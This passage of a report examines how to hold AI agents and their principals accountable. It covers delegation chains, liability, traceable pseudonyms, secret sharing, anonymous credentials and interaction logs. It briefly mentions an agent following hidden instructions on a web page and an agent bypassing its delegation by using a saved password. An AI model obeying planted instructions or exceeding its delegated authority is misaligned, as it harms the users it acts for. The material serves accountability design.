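If the token instead allowed any cabin up to €900, the order would pass every check, but the chain wouldn't show which agent dropped "cheap". The traveller's agent may have misunderstood the request or followed hidden instructions on a web page. Reece's requirements don't cover either problem, because they limit what an agent may do and don't address how well it reasons. An agent could also bypass the chain by using a saved password to order through the traveller's airline account, and the valid delegation would then prove nothing about the purchase. Bu (2026), in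 *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, warns against treating prior permission as evidence of what an agent did, or a record of what it did as evidence that anyone had permitted it.

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person can also be bound by an act they never authorised, if the other side reasonably believed that the agent had permission. South and colleagues expect verifiable delegation to reduce the need for this doctrine, because a seller could check the permission instead of relying on appearances. A seller that ignored a readable €300 limit might find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable. Courts have yet to work out how the doctrine applies to AI agents.

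Other legal rules may matter more than the delegation chain. Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, without needing a delegation chain, because the chatbot was part of its service. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which can release people from mistakes they make with an automated system that gives them no chance to correct them. A traveller who had typed the wrong budget might rely on that, even though the signed token contained the same wrong number.

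More parties may also be liable than those named in the chain. At a workshop that GLEIF helped to organise, Thomas Hardjono, one of South's co-authors, counted five in a typical agent payment: the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud company that runs the agent, the payment start-up and the bank. Each has separate obligations, which are by default unclear when software starts the payment. GLEIF accepts that its credentials can prove that someone authorised an agent in advance, but cannot determine how a court will interpret that.

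### Everyone in the chain learns the user's name

In a plain chain, every party that checks the authority also learns whose authority it is. Asor's method requires the agency and the airline to see every token back to the first, including the traveller's identifier. The airline needs a passenger's name, but a service that only compares fares doesn't. If they all receive the same identifier, they can combine their records of the traveller.

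The chain can also weaken the traveller's bargaining position. The payment agent's limit is €240, but the airline can see from the first token that the traveller was prepared to pay €300. In a company's chain, the recipient can see from the credentials which officer approved the agent.

The identity provider may learn even more. South and colleagues warn that, because services ask it to verify users, it can follow a person's agents from one service to the next. They note that an agent can avoid this by storing credentials and presenting them itself, and that these credentials can reveal only the facts a service needs. When a request moves between organisations, the first authorization server can also remove details. In an example from Schwenkschuster and colleagues, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account. However, their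 protocol requires the receiving server to reject a request if it can't identify the user.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an organisation show each recipient the full list of agents, part of it or only the current agent. The two shorter options hide intermediaries, but they don't work for a service that needs to know which agents handled the request earlier. They also don't hide the traveller unless the issuer replaces the traveller's name with a pseudonym. Companies that receive the same pseudonym can still match their records. Giving each company a different pseudonym would prevent this, but a court could then identify the traveller only if someone had kept a list of which pseudonyms belonged to whom.

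## Pseudonyms that can be traced to a person under legal process

Hadfield and colleagues want an independent registry to keep that list. Their plan came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators. An agent registers, names its principal and receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier, or PPID, which ties it to the principal without containing the principal's name. They compare the PPID to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can lead to the car's owner. However, a car shows the same plate everywhere, while an agent's PPID differs for each counterparty.

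The registry also stores a profile of each agent. One part, the "agent bill of materials", lists the AI models the agent uses, the tests run on those models or the agent, and the agent provider. The profile also names the principal and states what the agent is allowed to do and who approved those permissions. Other details, such as a short description of the agent's goal, depend on the industry. An agent can let a counterparty query parts of its profile.

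Each counterparty decides how much information to ask for. In the flight case, a fare-comparison site could ignore identity, and the booking agency could confirm only that the PPID exists. The airline might also check the agent's authority before accepting €850. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking for more when an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials.

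A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow, including the link between a PPID and its principal. If the agent caused harm, the third party would disclose some or all of it under due process of law. Suppose GitHub had accepted code changes only from agents with a PPID. Shambaugh could have taken MJ Rathbun's post and its PPID to court, and the court could have ordered the escrow holder to name the operator, no matter how often the operator had switched models.

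Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start building this on existing standards, without new legislation or a new government body. They leave open who would run the registry, how it would check a principal's identity and what a court would have to find before opening an entry. They write that counterparties could trace an agent by sending requests to the registry "as necessary", a much looser rule than due process. If an airline could look up any customer it liked, the identifier would do little to hide customers' identities from the airline.

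### Computing a different identifier for each counterparty

The proposal doesn't specify how to compute a PPID. One simple method uses HMAC, a standard way of combining a secret key with a hash function:

identifier = HMAC(*K*, principal, counterparty)

Here *K* is a key that only the registry knows. Suppose the traveller is number 48213 in the registry. The hotel site where the agent books a room receives HMAC(*K*, 48213, hotel site), and the travel insurer receives HMAC(*K*, 48213, insurer). Both are long strings that look random. Each company gets the same string every time the traveller's agent returns, so it can recognise a regular customer or block an abusive one. But if the two companies compare their customer lists, they won't find a string in common.

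They can't find the connection by guessing either. Ordinary hashes of registry numbers would be as easy to reverse as hashed phone numbers, but with HMAC the insurer would need *K* to test even one number.

The registry has *K*, so if a court gives it the insurer's string, it can compute HMAC(*K*, *p*, insurer) for each registered principal *p* until the result matches the string. An ordinary computer can do this for ten million people in under a minute.

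The registry can also use the same calculation to go from a named person to that person's identifier at every counterparty, and anyone who has those identifiers can search the counterparties' logs for them. An order to name the person behind one purchase is therefore much narrower than an order to find everything one person's agents have done, although the registry needs the same key, *K*, for both. A thief who stole *K* and the list of principals could make both kinds of search, including in old records. Replacing *K* would protect only new identifiers.

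The formula gives all of a person's agents the same identifier at a given counterparty. Adding an agent number would give each agent its own identifier, but someone whose agent had been banned could then return with a new agent.

The hotel site also has to check that the agent didn't copy its identifier from someone else. The registry can sign a statement that ties the identifier to the agent's public key, and the agent then signs its requests with the matching private key. The agent needs a different key pair for each counterparty, because two companies that saw the same public key could match their records. If the agent requests each identifier just before using it, the registry learns which sites the traveller is about to use. The registry could avoid this by issuing identifiers for thousands of common sites in advance.

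### Matching customers by what they buy

Companies can often match their customers without a shared identifier, most easily through payment details. If the traveller's agent pays the hotel site and the insurer with the same card number, the two companies can match the orders immediately. A bank can prevent this by issuing a separate card number for each merchant, but the orders still have other details in common.

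Suppose the hotel site and the insurer each receive 20,000 orders from agents in a day, and the traveller's agent buys insurance within two minutes of booking the room. The insurer receives about 28 orders in any two minutes. If travellers choose evenly among 60 departure dates and 14 lengths of stay, there are 840 combinations, so the chance that any other order in those two minutes has the same dates is about 3%. Real trips cluster around weekends and holidays, which makes false matches more likely, but comparing destinations would rule most of them out.

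The agent profile makes matching even easier. An unusual combination of models, permissions and spending limits can identify one agent among thousands, and a description of the agent's purpose may be enough on its own. Flanagan warned in December 2026 that the information that services exchange to trust an agent could let them track its user across services. Data brokers already track people across websites.

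Browser makers have worked on the same problem for years. *Blocking Identity Resolution Infrastructure* (2026), by engineers on WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, lists restrictions on cookies, separate storage for each website and continuing work against fingerprinting (recognising a device by its characteristics). These protections work inside the user's browser, so they cannot stop a hotel and an insurer from comparing bookings on their own servers. Only legal or contractual limits on how the companies use the data would stop them. Hadfield and colleagues call for clear rules on who may use identity data and for what purpose.

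### A pseudonym already in use

Cloudflare already computes a simpler kind of pairwise pseudonym. Its Hashed User ID is a stable string made from the username a person enters on a website, and the same username produces a different string on another site. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, the feature is optional and in early access for certain large customers. A website can use it to see which accounts are most active, or to block one of them.

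The company designed the feature to fight fraud, but it also suits personal agents that run on a provider's computers. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes such agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the website. Its examples include Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots (Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). If one Muse user abuses a shop, the shop can block that user's ID and keep serving other Muse users.

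The website can trace the ID back to an account. It receives the username at login and can have Cloudflare attach the ID to the same request, so it can easily record which ID belongs to which account. Cloudflare also sees the username, since it computes the ID from it, but Lee writes in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that the company doesn't log or store the username as part of this service. Neither Lee's post nor the documentation specifies whether the calculation uses a secret key, or who holds it. Without a key, anyone who knew the method could test likely usernames against an ID.

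A court would therefore go to the website and get whatever information the website had about the account. That might be a verified name and address, or only an email account opened under a false name. The ID may also lead to the wrong person if someone logged in with a stolen password. Lee reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used leaked credentials. An agent that searches for flights without logging in has no ID. A PPID would not depend on how carefully each website checks its customers, but someone other than the website would have to keep the record linking pseudonyms to people.

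### Who should hold the map

| Holder of the map | What a thief or dishonest insider could take | Whom a court would have to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Users' names, along with much of what their agents did | The provider |
| One government agency | The names and pseudonyms of everyone registered | The agency |
| Neutral registry | The names and pseudonyms of everyone registered with it | The registry |
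| Two bodies with half the map each | One half, which names nobody | Both bodies |
| Three bodies, any two of which can decrypt the map | An encrypted map and one share of the key | Any two of the three |

Providers of hosted agents already have much of the information that links pseudonyms to people, because they bill their customers and run the agents. SpruceID, in *Who Sent This Agent?*, warns that a provider with the complete record would have a valuable dataset on how people use agents, and that governments would be tempted to demand access to it. Users would also find it harder to leave that provider. No provider has the complete record when an operator switches between companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

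A government can check identities well because it issues the passports. But SpruceID, which builds identity systems for governments, points out that if one agency both issued the credentials and ran the system that processed them, it could see every transaction the agents made. The company prefers "identity trusts", which would be banks, fiduciaries or independent organisations that know which agent belongs to whom and disclose it only under defined conditions, much as banks already produce customer records in response to lawful requests. With several competing trusts, a single theft of records would expose fewer people, but a court would first have to find out which trust to ask.

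*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system China has built that splits the records linking agents to people between two government bodies. An individual first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security, partly through a face check. The ministry gives the State Information Center a reference number for this person but not the name. The Center links the number to the public key of the person's agent and issues a credential that the agent can use to show it acts for a verified person. The ministry can match the number to a name but doesn't know about the agent. To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the number and then orders the ministry to identify the person.

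Websites that deal with the agent hold nothing that names its owner, so they can't leak or sell that information. But both bodies belong to the same state, and no technical control stops an authority that can compel both. He and colleagues, three of whom work for state bodies that take part in the system, acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the Center can link all of one person's agents, and that an agent's sub-agents may share its key. In the flight case, a trace would then lead to the right person but not to the sub-agent that dropped "cheap".

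The HMAC method allows a similar division. One body could check passports and give each person a random number, and another could hold *K* and compute identifiers from those numbers without learning the names.

He and colleagues also consider leaving identity data with users, who would decide each time what to reveal. This protects people best against the state, but a user who had caused harm could refuse to reveal their identity. They suggest the choice should depend on whether people have more to fear from companies or from their government. Where courts can't restrain the government, they advise against building an escrow system.

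### Two keys out of three

Secret sharing can also enforce the division mathematically. Several holders each receive a number, and only a large enough group of them can recover the secret.

Take 5 as the secret, with three holders, any two of whom should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* (modulo 17),

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The holders receive the points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, so their shares are 8, 11 and 14. The secret is the value at *x* = 0.

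Two points determine a line, so the first and third holders can find the secret by combining their shares. The line rises by 14 − 8 = 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5. The first holder alone knows only that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1. The secret could still be 12, for example, with a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, so that nobody can try every possible secret.

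If the secret is the key to the whole map, recovering it to open one entry would expose all the others. Threshold decryption avoids this because the holders never put the key together. The registry encrypts each name with a fresh random value, which leaves a number *c* that is different for every entry. To open one entry, the first holder computes *c*⁸ and the second computes *c*¹¹. Anyone who receives both results can calculate

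(*c*⁸)² ÷ *c*¹¹ = *c*⁵,

which is what they need to decrypt that entry. They don't learn the 5, and *c*⁵ is useless for any other entry.

He and colleagues concede that such a scheme resists abuse better than China's division between two agencies. But institutions across a country would have to manage, replace and recover key shares, and a lawful trace would fail if too few of them responded. A government would probably appoint the holders, so their independence would still depend on politics. Threshold decryption is also pointless if one organisation keeps *K* and an unencrypted list of principals, because it can identify anyone without asking the holders.

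### Group signatures

A group signature lets an agent prove that it belongs to a registered group without showing any identifier. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets out the usual design, which has an issuer and an opener. The traveller joins the group through the issuer, receives a signing key and goes on a registration list. When the traveller's agent signs an order, the insurer can use the group's public key to verify that some registered member signed it, but can't tell which one. If a court later needs the name, the opener uses its secret key to identify the signer and produces a proof that others can check, so that a dishonest opener can't blame an innocent person.

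A ring signature, by contrast, has no opener, so nobody can identify the signer. *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) describes this anonymity as essential for whistleblowers but a limitation where people need accountability.

Group signatures protect the traveller better than a PPID does, because even the same insurer can't tell that two orders came from the same person. But the insurer also can't block someone who repeatedly causes trouble. *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for anonymous internet traffic, addresses this with a variant called traceable signatures. After a violation, the trusted authority can release data that lets others recognise everything the violator signed, while everyone else stays anonymous. The sender signs once per session, because signing every packet would be too slow.

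In this system, the authority may identify a sender only if a message breaks a rule that the receiver published in advance. A computer must be able to check the rule and get the same result every time, as it could with a ban on a particular word. This limits the authority's discretion, but few legal disputes are so simple. No such rule could determine whether MJ Rathbun's post was defamatory, so a judge would have to decide that before anyone opened the signature.

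### The argument over exceptional access

Any system that lets the authorities identify a person on demand resembles exceptional access, the long-standing demand from police and intelligence agencies for a way to read encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Secure messaging systems delete their keys soon after use so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages, but exceptional access would require somebody to keep the keys. It would also make the software more complex and so more prone to flaws. Whoever held the keys would become an attractive target. The specialists cited the theft of personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management as an example of the damage that one insecure institution can do. They also asked how a company could open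 messages for one government and refuse another.

A registry that opens a PPID learns the name linked to it but can't read any messages. The traveller's agent and the insurer can still encrypt everything they send each other and delete the keys as usual, so the objection about keeping message keys doesn't apply. Banks already hold identity records on similar terms. As He and colleagues note, remote financial services everywhere operate under know-your-customer rules.

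They argue that dividing the map between two agencies answers the objection that it would be a single target, because a thief who breaks into one agency gets only half. They think the division partly answers the objection about complexity, since it relies on separate institutions and adds no new cryptographic protocol. But they accept that it does not address the objection that building a tracing system makes tracing normal. They also expect conflict between countries. They think a country with independent courts should refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the first country's standards, so agents might trade mainly within groups of countries that trust one another's courts.

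The argument from narrowness is weaker when more information can be linked to the name. In the Chinese design, services keep a record of each verified call an agent makes, which He and colleagues describe as metadata that authorities can subpoena. If an agent has dealt with a pharmacy under one pseudonym for three years, opening that pseudonym once links a name to three years of purchases. Using a separate pseudonym for each counterparty limits the damage to one of them, provided that the registry doesn't also start from the person's name and list all of their identifiers. A court could order it not to, but with plain HMAC the key holder could still do so in secret.

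Under He and colleagues' design, someone harmed by an agent can find out who owns it only by starting a legal process, which few people would do over a small refund.

### Leaving a public trace of every opening

In China's system, each of the two agencies may log its own part of a trace, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to check the whole trace, because that would require access to both halves of the map linking pseudonyms to people. The person identified isn't notified. An authority that traced thousands of people without good reason might therefore go unnoticed.

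In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Frankle, Park and colleagues proposed a way to make secret surveillance orders in US courts more accountable. When a judge issues an order, the court posts a cryptographic commitment to a public ledger, which hides the order but prevents anyone from changing it later. The police and the company that receives the order also post commitments, with proofs that their actions match the order. The courts can jointly compute totals, such as the number of orders issued, without revealing individual cases to one another. When an order becomes public, anyone can check it against the court's commitment.

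For PPIDs, the court would post a commitment to its order on a public ledger before the registry opened an entry. The public could then count the openings, and the person identified could later check whether the order covered what the registry disclosed. But a registry that held the whole map from pseudonyms to people could still look someone up without leaving a record on the ledger.

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer went further in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021) by making publication a condition of decryption. One of their designs works only for messages encrypted after the authorities activate a warrant. It would not help in the flight case, because the agent bought the ticket before anyone went to court. Another design also covers older messages. It encrypts each message so that only someone with proof that a warrant is on the public ledger can decrypt it. This relies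 on a technique called extractable witness encryption, which had no practical implementation when they wrote.

A less demanding compromise combines the ledger with threshold decryption. Each of the three holders checks that the court's commitment is on the ledger before computing its part of the decryption, so one dishonest holder can't open an entry alone. Two dishonest holders could still open one together without leaving a trace. Requiring all three would prevent that, but a single holder that lost its share or refused to cooperate could then block every lawful request.

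## Proving a fact about a user without naming the user

A counterparty often doesn't need a name, even one that only a court can look up. If the traveller's agent rents an 18-rated film, the film site only needs to know that the traveller is an adult. A wholesaler may sell only to licensed traders, and a forum may want a real person behind each account. In each case a body such as a passport office or a trade regulator has already checked the fact and can sign a credential that states it. The agent then has to prove that fact without revealing the rest of the credential or anything that would let companies recognise the holder later.

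### Salted hashes

Every EU member state must offer a digital identity wallet, an app that stores such credentials, by the end of 2026. Lehmann (2026), in *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, sets out the wallet's method of selective disclosure, which means revealing some facts in a credential and hiding others. The issuer takes each fact about the traveller, such as the name, the birth date or "over 18: yes", and hashes it together with a random number called a salt. It then signs the list of hashes and a public key that belongs to the traveller's phone:

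*h*₁ = Hash(salt₁, fact₁), *h*₂ = Hash(salt₂, fact₂), …

credential = Sign(issuer's private key, *h*₁, *h*₂, …, phone's public key)

To prove the traveller's age, the wallet sends the film site the credential, the entry "over 18: yes" and the salt for that entry. The site hashes the entry with its salt, checks that the result is in the signed list and verifies the issuer's signature. The site can't work out the other entries from their hashes because it doesn't have their salts. If the issuer hadn't used salts, the site could guess the birth date as easily as a hashed phone number. The phone also signs a fresh random value from the site, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it without the phone's private key.

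All this takes almost no time to check. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) measured about 0.14 milliseconds for each of two common formats. But the wallet can reveal only what the issuer chose to list. If a site asks whether the traveller is over 21 and the credential has no entry for that, the wallet can't prove it without revealing the birth date.

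### Why companies can recognise the credential

The film site never receives the traveller's name, but it receives the issuer's signature and the phone's public key, which are the same each time the credential is shown. If the traveller's agent shows the same credential to a wine shop, the two companies can match their records as easily as if both had the same customer number for the traveller.

Issuers can prevent this by giving each wallet a batch of single-use credentials with different keys and signatures. Lehmann calls this expensive and cumbersome. The issuer also knows which signature went to which person, so it can still identify the traveller if the film site passes the signature on. EU law requires wallets to prevent anyone, including issuers, from tracking users this way without their consent. Lehmann concludes that the current design doesn't comply.

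### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

Anonymous credentials, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s, solve this problem by never showing the signature. The issuer checks the traveller's passport and signs the facts, and the wallet stores the signed facts. When a site asks for proof of age, the wallet computes a new proof that it holds a valid signature on facts that meet the age requirement. The site checks this proof with the issuer's public key. The wallet's proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

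A small example shows how this is possible. The wallet has a secret number, *x* = 7, and a public number *y* = 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out *x* from *y*. The wallet proves that it knows *x* as follows:

1. It picks a random number, here 4, and sends *t* = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The site replies with a random challenge, *c* = 3.
3. The wallet sends *s* = 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which it can shorten to 3 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.
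4. The site checks that 2ˢ equals *t* × *yᶜ* modulo 23. The left side is 2³ = 8. The right side is 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves a remainder of 8.

A cheat who didn't know *x* could prepare an answer to one challenge but would fail on any other, and real systems have too many possible challenges for the cheat to guess the right one. The site can't work out *x* from *s* because the random 4 hides it. Anyone who knew the challenge in advance could produce a convincing *t* and *s* without knowing *x*, so the messages can't contain any information about *x*.

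BBS signatures, named after their three inventors, work well with proofs of this kind. The wallet alters the issuer's signature with a new random number each time and proves that the original was valid. Two sites therefore can't match what they receive, and the issuer can't recognise its own signature. The wallet can also prove that the traveller is over 18 without revealing their birthday, by proving that the number of days since they turned 18 isn't negative. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the method with an account balance of 12, which equals 8 + 4. The prover shows that the hidden number is a sum of powers of two, without revealing which ones, and a negative number can't be written as such a sum.

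*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes tying each proof to the agent's principal and to one specific request, so that nobody can take a licensed trader's proof from one order and attach it to another. The proof hides the trader only among others who could have made it, so if a country has licensed six firms to trade in some chemical, even a perfect proof shows that the buyer is one of those six.

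### Proof sizes and times

Lehmann gives two reasons why the EU wallet doesn't use anonymous credentials yet. Regulated uses such as national identity cards require cryptography from an approved list. The wallet must also tie each credential to a key inside a phone's security chip, and these chips support only ECDSA, an ordinary signature scheme that wasn't designed for zero-knowledge proofs. The wallet can still prove that it has an ECDSA signature, but it has to turn the signature check into a long series of equations and prove that they all hold.

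The first three rows below are Lehmann's rough estimates. The last row is a measurement from a prototype in *A Scalable, Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Identity and Verifiable Data Sharing Framework* (2025).

| Method | Time | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|
| BBS credential, phone chip that supports a compatible scheme | About 10 ms | 1 kB |
| BBS credential, current phone chip | About 400 ms | 175 kB |
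| ECDSA credential, current phone chip | About 400 ms | 300 kB |
| Proof of age with a general-purpose system (zk-STARK) | 3.5 s to create, under 5 ms to check | 45 kB |

The EU is considering both designs that work with current chips for a second version of the wallet, and a European standards body is working on them.

It takes longer to prove that the issuer hasn't cancelled a credential without revealing which credential it is. When *ShadowPath* (2026) tested this on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S25, one proof system took about 3 seconds on each phone, and another took 39 seconds on the iPhone and 55 on the Galaxy. Three seconds is acceptable for a person buying a film, but an agent that compares fares on 100 sites would spend five minutes on proofs.

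### Capping an agent's requests without tracking it

An airline may not care who sends an agent to its website as long as the agent doesn't make 10,000 searches an hour. The airline can't use internet addresses or Web Bot Auth signatures to cap each user separately, because all of a provider's users can share them.

Privacy Pass, an existing standard, uses anonymous tokens instead. The provider lets each logged-in user collect, say, 100 tokens an hour, and the agent spends one per request. A token is a random number *k* with the issuer's signature on it, and the issuer signs *k* without seeing it. The user's software first multiplies *k* by a disguise made from another random number, *r*. In the version based on RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the issuer then computes

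(*k* × *rᵉ*)ᵈ = *kᵈ* × *r*,

where *e* is the issuer's public key, *d* is its private key, and raising a number to one and then the other gives back the original number. The software divides by *r* and is left with *kᵈ*, a valid signature on *k*. The airline checks the signature and refuses any *k* it has seen before. Neither the issuer nor the airline can tell whose token it was.

Each of these tokens requires half a kilobyte of traffic to issue, an agent can't safely use the same one at two sites, and nobody can cancel tokens that an abusive user already holds. Cloudflare tested two replacements. One of them, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), gives the agent a single credential that it can show up to *N* times at each site. Issuing a credential for 1,000 uses took the server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 tokens of a faster, older type. Each use took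 less than a millisecond to create and about as long to check, and added 288 bytes.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential contains a hidden balance. The agent proves that the balance is sufficient, and the server returns a new credential with a lower balance, without learning either balance. If the agent misbehaves, the server can deduct more credits or refuse to return a credential, which ends the agent's access. Each use takes more time and data, about 1.7 milliseconds and 1,867 bytes for the agent, and the agent has to wait for each new credential before making another request. In both systems the issuer and the website must share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only on sites that use Cloudflare.

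### PACT

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. The tokens should let websites admit people and authorised bots without puzzles, logins or tracking, according to *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026).

In the design described in Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), any site that can vouch for something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number, can act as an "Anchor" and give its users endorsements. If the traveller subscribes to a newspaper, the newspaper could be an Anchor. When the traveller's agent first visits the airline's site, the agent exchanges an endorsement for a credential with a hidden balance, much like ACT. The airline learns that the endorsement came from one of the Anchors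 it trusts but not which one, since a list of a person's subscriptions could identify them. After that, the airline learns only whether the agent is within its limit.

An agent can carry its user's own credential. The user then answers for the agent in a narrow sense, because an agent that floods the airline with searches also uses up the traveller's access. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an early IETF draft that grew out of PACT, notes that the site can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user is visiting. Alternatively, an agent provider can act as an Anchor and vouch for its agents separately.

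The number of requests a user can make depends on how many endorsements they can get. If a site allows *X* requests before it cuts off a credential, someone with *E* endorsements can make *X* × *E* requests. With 200 requests and six endorsements, that is 1,200. The site also can't give subscribers of a careful Anchor a higher starting limit than those of a lax one, since different treatment would reveal the Anchor. Mozilla expects sites to set the starting limit to suit the weakest Anchor they accept and to raise it for visitors who behave well.

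### One credential per person

PACT's press release on Business Wire describes sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" issuing tokens to show that a human is involved. But one person can collect tokens from many sites, so the number of tokens doesn't show how many people there are. Stopping one operator from running 500 accounts on a forum requires a stricter method.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements for a credential that shows its holder is a person. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one, and the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, which nobody can trace to the holder or link to the others, even if services and issuers pool their records. A state could offer one to everybody with a tax number, and issuers don't have to use fingerprints or eye scans. They argue that AI can't fake these credentials because it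 can't turn up in person at an office or break modern cryptography.

The pseudonym can come from a formula like the one for registries, with a crucial difference:

pseudonym = PRF(user's secret, website)

A PRF (pseudorandom function) is a keyed function such as HMAC. Here the key is a secret in the user's credential, and the wallet proves in zero knowledge that it used that secret. A forum can still recognise and ban a returning user, but no registry holds a key that could reveal who the user is.

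When Adler and colleagues wrote, the Canadian province of British Columbia already had a related "Person Credential". The larger projects since then don't meet their definition of a personhood credential. The EU wallet relies on government identity checks, but issuers can still trace it. PACT aims to prevent tracing but doesn't limit each person to one credential. Even a credential that met the definition would show only that a person is behind an account, and that person could still have an agent write all the posts.

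### Nobody to name afterwards

If nobody can reverse the proof, it can't be used to find the principal after an agent has caused harm. Had GitHub required a personhood credential, it could have banned MJ Rathbun's operator permanently, whatever account names the operator chose. But Shambaugh still wouldn't have known whom to sue, and a court order to the issuer would have produced only a list of everyone with a credential.

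Rescorla and Barnes (2026) accept this limit in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an early draft that applies the same methods to bots. Their system lets a site cap each bot's requests or admit only bots that meet some condition, such as belonging to a registered company. It doesn't let a site keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot has done. They designed it this way to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots, but they warn that some abuse becomes harder to notice, such as a bot trying stolen passwords across many visits.

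These methods therefore suit admission rules and limits much better than investigations. A court may still find the traveller through a card payment or an internet address, but the proof itself won't help. Group signatures and registry pseudonyms make it possible to identify the person, but they require trust in whoever controls that ability. An airline could use anonymous tokens for fare searches and a traceable pseudonym for an €850 purchase. It could then link the purchase to searches made in the same session, but not to searches from last month.

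### Issuers, borrowed credentials and people without papers

A zero-knowledge proof is no more reliable than the issuer's original check. If a regulator licenses a fraudulent trader, the trader's proofs will still be valid. Anonymity makes such errors harder to find, because a site that sees abuse can't tell which issuer let the abuser in. A thief who stole an Anchor's key could create unlimited endorsements that look like everyone else's. Mozilla proposes that wallets submit encrypted reports of which Anchor they used. Several parties would add up these reports to score each Anchor without seeing any individual report. Rescorla and Barnes point out that an issuer could also recognise users by signing each one's credential with a different key, so users' software has to check that everyone gets the same key.

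An adult can also lend a credential to a teenager, or rent it to a stranger's agent. Tying the credential to a phone's security chip stops people from copying it but not from lending the phone. Hosted agents make this harder to control because they run in data centres. Either the phone must sign for the agent each time, or the user must entrust a key to the provider, which could then use it without asking. Request limits make a borrowed credential less useful, and a limit of one credential per person means that someone who wants 500 has to find 500 willing people. *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) predicts that people will farm tokens for sale anyway, and that the remedy will be hardware attestation, in which a device proves to websites that it runs approved software. Google abandoned a plan for this in 2023. Mozilla opposes the approach because device makers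 would decide which browsers people may use.

Some people can't get a credential. A personhood credential based on tax numbers would exclude anyone without a tax number, and websites couldn't distinguish that person's agent from one with nobody behind it. Adler and colleagues say designers must address fair access, and suggest having several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence. According to the critique of PACT, users of the anonymity network Tor, people with unusual browsers, and archivists and researchers whose software visits websites automatically could also be left out. Mozilla answers that sites can fall back on puzzles or a login for visitors without endorsements, who would then be no worse off than today. However, Mozilla also reports that AI now solves those puzzles faster and more reliably than people do, which gives sites a reason to drop them. Proofs can also be slow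 on cheaper phones. In *ShadowPath*'s tests, the faster proof system took more than ten seconds on a Galaxy A54, over three times as long as on the newer Galaxy S25.

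## Recording interactions between agents

A court that knows who is behind every agent in the flight case still has to find out which agent made the mistake. The delegation chain can't show this if the traveller allowed any cabin up to €900. The court needs to see what each agent received and passed on.

### Three logs that don't join up

Suppose the court obtains the ordinary system logs of all three companies. The log from the traveller's agent provider might show that session 41 contacted the booking agency at 10:02. The agency's log might show that order 5520 arrived at 10:02, and the airline's log might show that the agency bought a business-class seat at 10:05. Engineers mostly keep these logs to check that their own servers work, so they often omit the wording of messages, and each company numbers its records in its own way. If 200 orders reached the agency in the same minute, the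 court couldn't tell from the time alone that order 5520 came from session 41.

The companies' other records are also incomplete. Tracing systems follow a request through a company's own servers, and authorisation systems record which permissions an agent had. Kühlewind (2026) argues in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that companies have no common way to join these records across organisations.

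*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) tested how much difference the missing links make, using 15 combinations of communication protocol and type of risk. Its measure, the F1 score, falls when an investigation misses an agent at fault or blames an innocent one. The score averaged 29.7% with the protocols' own records and 95.5% with records that linked each message to the agent that received it, how that agent used it and the harm that followed. With one protocol's own records, the score was zero for all five types of risk. In the test, a single system kept the evidence from every agent, but the flight's records belong to at least three companies.

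### A trace identifier and four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz, whose draft introduced the flight example, want each party to record its own actions instead of having a central observer record them all, so that a court doesn't have to trust one party for the whole account. A trace identifier, a label passed along with the task from agent to agent, lets an investigator link the records afterwards.

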